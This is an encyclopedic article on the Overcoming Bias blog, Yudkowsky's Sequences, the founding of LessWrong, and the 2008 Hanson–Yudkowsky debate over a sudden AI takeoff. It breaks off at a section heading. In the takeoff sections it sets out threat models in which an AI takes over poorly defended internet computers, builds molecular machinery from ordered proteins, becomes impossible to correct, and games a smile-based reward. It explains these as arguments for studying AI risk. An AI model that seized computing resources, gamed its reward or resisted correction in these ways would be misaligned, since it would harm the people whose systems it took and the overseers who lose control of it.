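# Overcoming Bias: the Hanson–Yudkowsky blog and its role in AI risk thought

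## The group blog, the Sequences and the split that made LessWrong, 2006–2009

Overcoming Bias is a blog about why people believe false things and how they might do better. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started it as a group blog in November 2006. For a little over two years, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, wrote most of the posts. Later writers on AI risk know the blog for the Sequences, several hundred linked essays on reasoning by Yudkowsky, and for a late 2008 debate in which the two men argued, in a series of posts, over how suddenly AI might overtake the world. In 2009 the Sequences became the first content of a bigger site, LessWrong.

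### A forum about error

The notice *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (23 November 2006) presents the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied humanity's long-term prospects. It quotes Hanson's founding statement, in which he wrote that overconfidence and wishful thinking distort people's beliefs, yet people think they have already corrected for this. He proposed that people spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on becoming less biased in general.

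Econlib, an economics site, hosts a seven-step argument for why that trade might be worthwhile. Beliefs contain many errors, and people will make real sacrifices to reduce them. Some errors have causes specific to one subject, while others come from stable general tendencies. People can find workable corrections for a good share of these causes, and correcting a general tendency often takes less effort, for the error it removes, than correcting a local one. The argument depends most on that final step. If people can't apply a correction learned in one subject to another, a blog on bias in general has no advantage over studying the subject itself.

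The blog's banner was a painting of Ulysses tied to the mast, with the crew's ears plugged against what Hanson called the "severely biased" song of the Sirens. Hanson at first preferred to call the site a forum. *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery* quotes him as saying that forum authors mainly talk to each other and don't mind listeners, whereas blog authors write for an audience. An early notice to authors, *Contributors*, already leans towards the audience, asking them to make half their posts accessible to a wide readership and to keep each one to about a screenful. Yudkowsky, who would soon write 40,000 words a month, does not seem to have followed the second request.

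Overcoming Bias' *About* says a few dozen people wrote for the blog. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces 21 names from one of the earliest saved copies. They include the philosophers Bostrom, Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, the programmer Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute, and Carl Shulman, who later researched AI risk. Most of them wrote little. Yudkowsky's *Misc Meta* (2007), a housekeeping post from about a year into the blog, lists only eight people with ten or more posts: Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, Bostrom, Finney, the statistician Andrew Gelman, James Miller, Hanson and Yudkowsky.

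Foreign Policy (2007) described Hanson as a pioneer of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price works as a shared estimate of its probability. His early posts, listed by date in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, show the same interest in what institutions can do about error, and a taste for unflattering comparisons. In "Moral Overconfidence", one of his first posts, Hanson observed that students admit to cheating, lying and theft, yet 75 percent of them think they are more ethical than their peers. Yudkowsky came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He focused on the individual mind, and his first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", treats reasoning as something a person can train like a muscle.

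### What "bias" meant

Less than a week after the blog began, its contributors disagreed about what bias is. On 25 November, Bostrom proposed that a bias is any non-rational factor that pushes a person's beliefs in some domain steadily in one direction. Hanson answered the next day in *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?* (2006) with an economist's definition of bias as "cheaply avoidable error".

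Hanson reasoned that if minds were built only to reduce error, everybody would already be doing that as well as their time and information allowed, and a group devoted to the task would have nothing to add. But beliefs also serve other purposes, such as making other people like or respect us. His example is overconfidence, which leads others to think well of us but makes our beliefs about ourselves less accurate. Someone willing to give up part of that social benefit can therefore become more accurate without studying his own abilities any further, by remembering to be modest or by joining a group whose norms reward modesty. The stricter version of the definition is therefore "belief error especially avoidable by sacrificing other belief functions". A commenter asked what to call error that is hard to avoid, and where the line falls. Hanson replied that reducing error always takes some effort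 or sacrifice, and that the blog was interested in ways of doing it that took less than usual.

The current text of Yudkowsky's *What's a bias again* (2006) defines biases by their cause, as the obstacles to truth that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery". This excludes ignorance due to the cost of information or to limited computing power, as well as false beliefs that a person has learned, which Yudkowsky calls mistakes. Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, because he had no way to find out about it. But if Plato thought philosophers would make the best kings because he was one, and this came from an instinct for self-promotion that all humans share, then it was a bias, whether or not anyone had warned him. One reader pointed out a problem with requiring that all humans share the tendency, which is that one that looks universal would turn out never to have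 been a bias if somebody found a culture that lacked it.

Another commenter on the same post quotes an experiment on hindsight that applies both definitions. One group received the information a city had when it decided not to hire a watchman for a bridge. A second group was also told that a flood had then occurred. A third was told of the flood and explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias. Everyone was to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent. In the first group, 76 percent judged a flood too unlikely to need precautions. In the second, 57 percent found the city negligent, as did 56 percent of the third.

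This fits Yudkowsky's account reasonably well, because the error is systematic and survives a direct warning. It fits Hanson's less well, because the easiest remedy, telling people to watch out, had no effect. The commenter suggested refusing to learn the outcome before judging the decision. Where somebody can arrange that, the error is once again easy to avoid, though through a procedure rather than individual effort.

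Readers were still arguing over the word "bias" in August 2007, when one at Econlib complained that a bias is only a predisposition, often a necessary one, and that the blog's name begged the question. Another reader replied that statisticians call a measure biased when it misses in a consistent direction, like a golfer with a slice.

### The Sequences

Yudkowsky (2008), a personal web page that he later updated, says that he posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009 and that the whole blog, including Hanson's posts, received around 250,000 page views a month. He posted daily as an experiment in writing faster. In *Misc Meta*, he reports 40,965 words of posts for November 2007, about 1,400 a day.

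Yudkowsky's main concern was AI, and LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces his decision to spend two years on this to SL4, a mailing list he had started around 2001 to discuss the most extreme future technologies. He grew frustrated with members who, he thought, could not follow an argument. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should move a probability, but failed. He then withdrew to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the skills such research needs until there were enough people to carry it on. The memoir *My recollection of how this all got started* supports this account. Its writer, an SL4 member, remembers being so bad at a simple Bayesian problem that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem in response. This is one person's memory, written down some twenty years later, though it is slightly more credible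 because it is unflattering to the writer.

Yudkowsky also cites a teaching rule in *Misc Meta* that people should learn rationality on problems that do not distract them before turning to ones that do, such as politics and the end of the world. He sometimes broke this rule. His essay "When None Dare Urge Restraint", on the American response to the attacks of September 2001, reached first place on Reddit, and he was about equally pleased and uneasy.

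The essays depend heavily on one another, and Yudkowsky advised reading them in the order he wrote them. In the summer of 2007 he wrote about what counts as evidence or an explanation. That autumn he turned to how motives, politics and group loyalty corrupt judgement, and to how evolution works. In the first half of 2008 he covered the misuse of words and how everyday things relate to the physics beneath them, and wrote a long series on quantum mechanics. He wrote about ethics that summer. In the autumn he recounted his past errors about AI, which led into the debate with Hanson. Around the new year he asked what would make a future worth wanting. LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2009 articles summaries* describes one essay from this last group, about a worry that a world without pain would contain no stories worth telling. The essays later became a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

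"Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence", from August 2007, shows the method at its most mathematical. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself an ominous sign. Yudkowsky's reply is a theorem. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a secret network of saboteurs exists and $E$ the observation of sabotage. Then

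$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

Today's probability is the average of the probabilities that would follow each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. If seeing sabotage would raise the probability of a network, seeing none must lower it. In an invented example, the chance of a network is 20 percent, a network would commit sabotage by now with probability 60 percent, and sabotage would occur without one with probability 10 percent. Sabotage then raises the probability of a network to 60 percent, and its absence lowers it to 10 percent. Warren could have argued that a clever network would lie low, which would make the absence of sabotage only weak evidence against one. He could not consistently treat both sabotage and its absence as evidence for a network.

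"The Bottom Line", from the following month, uses a parable about two sealed boxes up for auction, one of which holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "and therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a blank page and then fills the space above with every sign that points to box B. The signs may all be genuine, but the conclusion depends only on who paid him, because he fixed it before looking at any of them. A curious inquirer lists the signs for and against first and writes the conclusion last. Yudkowsky tells readers that their own chance of being right depends on the process that actually settled their conclusion, and that reasons they compose afterwards do not improve it.

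Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the autumn of 2008, presents his younger self as someone who had settled on his conclusion in advance. He compares himself to a teenager who skips the seat belt because death isn't quite real to him. Yudkowsky always wore the belt, but he could not believe that the future itself could die. He granted that molecular machinery might wipe out humanity, yet held that if people survived, a greater-than-human intelligence would arrive and would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he took up the problem of what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes, he did not feel that failure could happen. The essay shows what the lessons in reasoning were for, since it describes ordinary wishful thinking about the question that Yudkowsky cared about most.

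### The split

On 17 November 2008, just before his debate with Hanson began, Yudkowsky asked readers in *Whither OB?* (2008) what should become of the blog. He explained that Hanson planned to cut back soon and that he himself was far behind on other work. They could recruit perhaps seven good authors to write one post a week each. They could open a community site where anyone could post, readers would vote and editors would promote the best posts. Or they could close the blog and leave the archive online. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the blog going at a slower pace and also try the community site. He noted that the most popular post so far, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture, was by an occasional contributor, Kai Chang. The Oxford institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered money.

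Many readers were doubtful. One called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and saw little point in it without them. Several cited Digg and Reddit as proof that voting makes discussion worse, and one predicted that a rationalist community would attract people who think they are rational and don't want to become more so. Hanson had misgivings about rationalist clubs too. One of his lunch companions at George Mason University responded to his misgivings at Econlib, arguing that social pressure often increases bias but that a group can also use it to reduce bias, as their own table did with its norm of "bet or change your mind".

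LessWrong launched in stages, so accounts differ on whether it began in February or March 2009. The domain name was registered on 10 December 2008. In January Yudkowsky described a site built on Reddit's open source code, with Overcoming Bias as its front page, to which editors would promote the best posts. According to Rice's timeline, a test version opened on 26 February. By then Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom had revised some of these plans. Users could register, comment in threads and vote, but only administrators could post. Yudkowsky's *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009) opened posting on 5 March to anyone whose comments had earned 20 upvotes. Hanson wrote two of the first posts. The connection between the sites was reduced to each listing the other's five latest posts in its sidebar.

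Yudkowsky moved his old essays to LessWrong and forwarded the old addresses. Besides ranking content, the voting system hid a comment from most readers once its score fell to minus three, and it limited each user's downvotes to four times their own score. These rules appear in *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a page he later revised, which also credits the Future of Humanity Institute with bringing readers the site.

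LessWrong later became a main venue for debate about AI risk, but the subject was off limits for its first two months. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) and the singularity (the expected point at which machine intelligence rapidly outpaces ours) until the end of April 2009. He had announced the pause on 9 February, saying that Overcoming Bias had lately given too much room to the singularity and too little to rationality. Users began referring to "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

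### What came of it

LessWrong started with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias. Hanson was among its first authors, and the same Oxford institute backed it. At its peak, from 2011 to 2013, it drew more than 15,000 page views a day, according to LessWrong's own history, nearly double the old blog's traffic. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander began posting there within two weeks of its opening, and the EA Forum describes him as a regular contributor. In February 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which became a second centre for the same readers.

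It seems safer to say that the blog revived the rationalist community than that it created it. The community is a loose network of people, many of them around San Francisco, who share this vocabulary and often a worry about AI. The LessWrong team's *A brief history of LessWrong* credits the Sequences with attracting it. But according to the SL4 member's *My recollection of how this all got started*, many of the people and most of the concern about AI were already in place by 2006, and the blog revived the community after a lull.

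Hard numbers are scarce, and the few available concern Yudkowsky's later work. According to Rice's timeline, MIRI questioned nearly all the donors who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013, and four had first come across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project granted $1,035,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the LessWrong circle and teaches reasoning in workshops. It also gave MIRI $500,000 that year, "despite our strong reservations" about the institute's technical research.

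Having written for the blog is weak evidence that it shaped someone's later work. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI risk to the general public, but he had been writing on the subject since the 1990s and was running the Oxford institute before the blog existed. The case for the blog's influence is somewhat stronger for the three people who joined Hanson as co-bloggers in 2012, when he wanted time to write a book, because it gave them a platform fairly early in their careers. Carl Shulman, who had been on the contributor list since 2006, went on to research AI risk and advise funders. Rob Wiblin became the host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Katja Grace came to lead AI Impacts, a project that surveys thousands of AI researchers on when they expect machines to outperform people and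 how badly they think it could go.

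## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff by one AI

Hanson opened the debate on Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008, and it ran through December. He and Yudkowsky mostly took turns, often answering each other within a day. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that a project making computer copies of human brains could set off a sudden takeoff once it was able to copy its own engineers and run the copies faster than people.

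Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The following spring Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, asked the writer Kaj Sotala for a summary, according to the LessWrong Wiki's index of the posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. MIRI collected all of this in a free ebook of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) put the book's length at 730 pages. He thought Sotala's 56-page summary was fair but not very necessary, and he finished the book somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky than by Hanson.

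Much of the debate is about how to argue. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's estimates. They took their disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was making a mistake, and kept looking for it. Häggström doubts that their disagreement implies a mistake, because nobody can say which prior beliefs are right.

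On 1 December, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point "go foom", meaning that within weeks or even hours it would become far smarter than anything else around. It could then produce technology that would take people decades. It could do this without a robot body, by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours, and building molecular machinery from them. He observed that most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen inside one project. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

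Yudkowsky credited the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the name for this process, recursive self-improvement, to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001.

### Search, and what does the searching

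Yudkowsky's argument starts with the origin of life. In "The First World Takeover", he describes the universe before life as having no cumulative search. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass this trait on to other stars, so how long each new star burned was again left to chance.

Then a molecule appeared that copied itself. If its chance of forming was $10^{-30}$ and it made $10^{10}$ copies, the chance of coming across that pattern rose to $10^{-20}$. That is a big change, but Yudkowsky thinks the copying errors mattered far more. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and errors in copying those produced still better ones. He stresses that the amount of living material did not matter. Replacing several tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have moved life forward by billions of years.

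He concludes from this that nobody could have predicted the event by extending earlier trends, because nothing like it had happened before. He also argues that it was extremely local, since everything alive today descends from one small group of atoms and none of the gains spread to the surrounding rocks.

Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", written in June 2008 but placed among the November posts in the ebook, gives the general idea. An optimization process is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly not produce a working vehicle, but engineers can build one, and natural selection can produce cats. Yudkowsky calls the things such a process produces the object level and the process itself the meta level.

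In Yudkowsky's reading of history, the meta level has hardly ever changed. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but their genes did not make natural selection work any better. The exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, were so powerful that biologists divide the history of life by them. Human beings invented writing and science to help them think, but they still think with the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compares this to someone leaping from island to island, who makes faster and faster progress on the same legs because good islands tend to lie near even better ones.

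Yudkowsky refused to use the record of economic growth to forecast the progress of an AI that could rewrite its own design. He saw no reason to expect past trends to hold when the AI would be changing the intelligence that drove its progress. By contrast, if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would start doubling every seven years or so, since the basic design of the human mind would stay the same.

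### Where the jumps come from

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and its sequel the next day, *Recursion, Magic*, list five reasons to expect sudden jumps.

A cascade is a series of different developments, each of which makes the next possible. Only a few million years separate humans from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky guesses that in that time modelling other minds helped our ancestors model themselves, which made language possible, which led to politics and made wit more valuable. He admits that we cannot confirm this order from fossils. His second example is farming, which led to trade and records of debt, and so to writing. Farming surpluses also fed people who could spend their whole lives on one subject.

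In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, and with layer 57 in place he withdrew the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step, until finally it kept rising. At a $k$ of only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes. Adding one layer to the 56 already in place had greatly changed how the pile could behave.

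Yudkowsky himself says the comparison is loose. Neutrons all have the same effect, whereas a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. The pile shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has one and no indication of where it would be.

Insight, the third cause, is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. Calculus did this for physics. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, is a similar case in evolution, because it can make many more kinds of protein than when it first evolved. Yudkowsky expects an AI to jump ahead once it understands AI theory the way human researchers do.

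Recursion occurs when an AI improves the same abilities it is using to do the work. Yudkowsky shows that the gains can easily level off. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself. Suppose this makes it 20 percent faster, and the extra speed lets it find more improvements, each a fifth the size of the last. The total gain goes from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25. In the pile analogy, $k$ is 0.2.

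His other example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including some that could change other rules and themselves. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI built up to 2008, but its changes led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. He thinks it lacked insight, even though it was recursive.

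Yudkowsky uses "magic" to mean advances that we cannot foresee because whoever makes them is smarter than we are. The Victorians predicted giant engines but not nanotechnology, even though it came from other humans. Magic is the weakest item on the list because it would support almost any forecast of surprising progress.

*Hard Takeoff*, from 2 December, adds a cause that requires no cleverness, which is that an AI could acquire more hardware. An AI might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, fifty years become five, and each later improvement runs on all the new hardware. The human line took about five million years to grow its brain fivefold, while a program might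 spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Computers also have an advantage in speed, since a processor in 2008 performed some two billion steps a second and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Yudkowsky thought people didn't yet know how to use such machines for thinking, and that thought might abruptly speed up once somebody worked it out.

### Why Engelbart's tools did not take off

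In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and so at building computers. Hanson had asked why this did not lead to a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky answers that very little of the benefit fed back into further improvements.

Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as moving text around a page. Most of the work happens in brain circuits that people cannot observe or alter. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent. Yudkowsky says things might have gone differently if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

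Engelbart also relied on the rest of the world for chips, electricity and most new ideas. If a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses and becomes 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. A project can outpace everyone else only if it produces most of what drives its progress. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do this because it would do the thinking as well as supply the tools.

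Häggström was not sure that this settles it. Perhaps writing is 2 percent of research and the thinking an AI could take over is 90 percent, but he asked whether that is a difference in kind, since the remaining 10 percent would become the bottleneck. Arithmetic supports his doubt. If a machine does a share $s$ of the work instantly and the rest goes at its old pace, research speeds up by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$. That limit is 1.02 for a share of 2 percent and 10 for a share of 90 percent, which would be enormous but still finite. A foom therefore requires the AI to take over the remaining tenth as well, including experiments, manufacturing and deliveries, or to find a way to do without them.

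### Folding the curve

Yudkowsky's shortest statement of the mathematics replaces

$$y = f(t) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y).$$

In the first equation, progress depends only on how much time has passed, while in the second, its speed depends on how much progress has already been made. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from 5 December, explains this with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His income never changes, but if he used the $500 to buy more bonds, his wealth would grow exponentially.

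Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation, but a slightly more general version shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. The equation and the numbers that follow are an illustration and are not his. Let $I$ be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the pace, and the exponent $a$ measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The solution is

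$$I(t) = \bigl(1 + (1-a)\,c\,t\bigr)^{1/(1-a)} \quad\text{for } a \neq 1, \qquad I(t) = e^{ct} \quad\text{for } a = 1.$$

When $a$ is between 0 and 1, ability grows like a power of time, so its percentage growth slows down. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, ability becomes infinite at the finite time $1/((a-1)c)$, though in practice some physical limit would stop it first. With $c$ at 0.1 per year:

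| Exponent | Ability after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| $a = 1$ | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| $a = 1.5$ | 4 | 400 | infinite |

Halfway through, the three are still fairly close together, so someone with a rough measure of ability might not be able to tell which one they were living in.

Yudkowsky bases his expectation of strong feedback on evolution. Selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as big as one would expect for a primate of our size, yet it can do vastly more than a chimpanzee's. Better brains therefore do not seem to have become much harder to find as evolution approached ours. After that, human brains barely changed, but the knowledge they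 produced still grew exponentially or faster. If that knowledge could be used to improve the brain's own design, Yudkowsky expects either a stall or an explosion. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compares to flying through a keyhole.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one lineage and concerns how hard it was for blind mutation to find better brains, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an engineer. Yudkowsky mentions this as a possible loophole but thinks it unlikely. Hanson replied that the difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

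Readers also objected to the keyhole argument. One pointed out that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the curve and still rule out the middle of the range. Yudkowsky replied that you don't need to know an asteroid's path to estimate how small a region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He said that people would experience only a narrow band of speeds as gradual, and that an AI would probably fall outside it. Phil answered that an AI doesn't start at a random speed, because people do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and it continues to need them to build its parts. This seems right about the beginning of a takeoff, but it doesn't settle how long the AI would depend on people.

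Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 technical report that closes the ebook. He calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability one gets by using existing ability to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. It corresponds roughly to $a$ in the illustration above, but the report gives no value for it. Yudkowsky reviews human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, which people had offered as evidence, and finds that each can be interpreted in more than one way. He proposes that everyone write down the curves they believe in, so that historical evidence can rule some of them out, and he treats the subject as an open problem. Häggström found the report more rigorous than the blog posts and recommended reading it after them.

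### Why one AI, and why its goals decide the outcome

A fast takeoff could still be shared among thousands of AIs that sell each other their improvements. Yudkowsky explains why he doubts this in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality".

Yudkowsky started with specialised AIs. He argued that an economy that could make toasters and nothing else would be very strange, because the industries behind a toaster can make many other things, and he thought the same of human abilities. A chess program can win by inhuman methods, but he did not expect anyone to build a machine that could do biology research at a human level and could not learn other jobs.

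His second reason is that AIs would find it hard to trade what they know. In 2008, programmers could get databases of chess games, but they could not buy learned concepts and add them to a new program. Two AIs that see the same apple and think about it separately will store their thoughts in different forms, even if they run the same code. Improvements to the code would be even harder to pass between different designs. An AI clever enough to understand and adapt somebody else's improvement could already do AI research, and by then, he thought, the takeoff would have begun. Each AI would therefore keep most of its gains, and the first to get $k$ above 1 would move far ahead of the others.

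Even if he was wrong and AIs did trade improvements freely among themselves, Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe. The AIs would have no way to install the improvements in a human brain, and little reason to spend what would feel to them like a year explaining an idea to someone who could barely follow it.

Yudkowsky also listed what should not happen if he was right. An AI should not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past human level without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off. A varied population of specialised AIs should not grow rich together through trade. He allowed that programmers might push an AI by hand to average human ability, but said this would be some evidence against his view.

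If one AI does outgrow the rest of the world, the outcome depends on its goals. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he did not use "unFriendly" to mean dominant. A mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly, so long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. But nobody could correct it if its goals turned out wrong.

Three months earlier, in "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" on Overcoming Bias (2008), he had explained how easily they might. His example is a proposal to reward an AI whenever people smile, on the theory that happy people smile, so the AI should learn to make people happy. Yudkowsky compares this to knowing that a higher flame boils water faster. Such reasoning gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and it works in a kitchen because the cook watches the pot.

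A superintelligence would look for every route to its goal, including ones its makers hadn't thought of. It might fix people's faces into permanent smiles, or cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Even if these were forbidden, an AI told to create happiness might build countless tiny programs, each with a happiness counter set to a huge number, because a machine wouldn't naturally arrive at what people mean by "happy". If it got happiness right but ignored everything else people value, it might replace humanity with creatures content to sit in jars.

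The flaw in the AI's goal would exist at any speed of takeoff, but in a slow one people might notice the first odd results and intervene. In the foom Yudkowsky described, they would not have that chance, so he wanted researchers to solve the problem of goals before anyone built such an AI. He again used the example of Fermi's nuclear pile, whose output doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons were delayed. Without that delay, the same neutron multiplication factor, $k$ = 1.0006, can double the output in a tenth of a second.

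In "What I Think, If Not Why", on 11 December, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years, so it depends less on speed than the word "foom" suggests. He expected that the builders of the first AI to take off would understand it poorly. Its goals would drift while it changed itself haphazardly, then stay fixed forever once it learned to protect them. He also did not want the builders of a Friendly AI to write their own values into it. In the comments on "Sustained Strong Recursion", he told Hanson that most self-improving AIs would not take off ("most AIs won't hockey-stick"), and that one whose output was flat or limited could stay stuck for a billion years.

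## Hanson's case for a gradual, widely shared transition

Hanson also expected machines to overtake people, and he expected the change to be very fast by ordinary standards. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he thought that could shrink to months or even weeks. But he saw no good reason to expect one project with a tiny share of the world's resources to leave everyone else behind.

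### Growth modes

Hanson prefers the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases. Here the similar cases are the few times the whole human economy sped up. He divides history into growth modes, eras that each had a fairly steady growth rate.

| Growth mode | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
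| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

If a new mode brings a speed-up in the same range, the economy will double every three to twelve weeks. In June 2008, Hanson estimated a week to a month in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He later became more cautious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a rebuttal of a post he wrote in 2023, quotes him as expecting a transition within the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy would double "every few months or faster". An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so this is gradual only compared with a foom.

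Hanson also thinks each earlier speed-up happened because people had found a better way to share innovations. He makes this case in "A History of Foom" (2013), which Arjun Panickssery reposted with other posts by Hanson as *Our Future*. Early humans could copy each other's behaviour reliably, so useful habits accumulated without genetic change. Farmers had long trade routes, and anyone who bought a domesticated seed got the innovation without having to learn how it was bred. Industry began with amateur scientists who ran small trials on their farms and reported the results, through journals and meetings, to farmers with similar crops and climates. If Hanson is right, a project that isolates itself to protect its secrets gives up what drove every earlier speed-up.

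Three cases are not many to forecast from, and Hanson wrote in November 2008 that long-term trends are suggestive but not strongly so. The oldest case also fits Yudkowsky's story fairly well, since modern humans began as a small population in Africa and every other kind of human is now gone. Hanson replies that information now leaks much more easily than it did then. Farming and industry both spread to large populations that had not invented them.

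### UberTool

Hanson opened the debate with a thought experiment, "Fund UberTool?", which comes first in the ebook by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a group of tools can all improve each other. An imaginary firm called UberTool claims to have found an unusually good group and asks a venture capitalist for millions of dollars. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it intends to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement do occur, but they usually run out quickly, and at most three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

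The next day he offered Douglas Engelbart as the closest real case. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds a sensible observer would have given this team of taking over the world. Engelbart never suggested that it would, and other firms made fortunes from his ideas. Yudkowsky's answer about weak feedback explains why Engelbart's tools did not take off, but an investor would still want to know how to recognise tools that will.

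In "Friendliness Factors", on 16 November, Hanson turned this into a general question about competition, asking how far ahead the best firm will be when several are developing the next lawn mower or mobile phone. The gap tends to be larger if the firms start with unequal resources, if past wins make it easier to win again, or if the first to arrive can cheaply seize and defend something valuable. It also grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones. It shrinks when firms buy parts from each other, use common standards or learn each other's secrets, and antitrust law can limit it too. Adding competitors usually brings the runner-up closer to the winner but leaves the average firm further behind.

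The list makes the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky more definite than the word "foom" does. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter a great deal and AIs to have trouble using each other's improvements, while Hanson expected many small improvements and a lot of leakage. Hanson also argued that anyone who fears a single dominant winner should promote shared standards and the spread of information.

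### Why he expected emulations first

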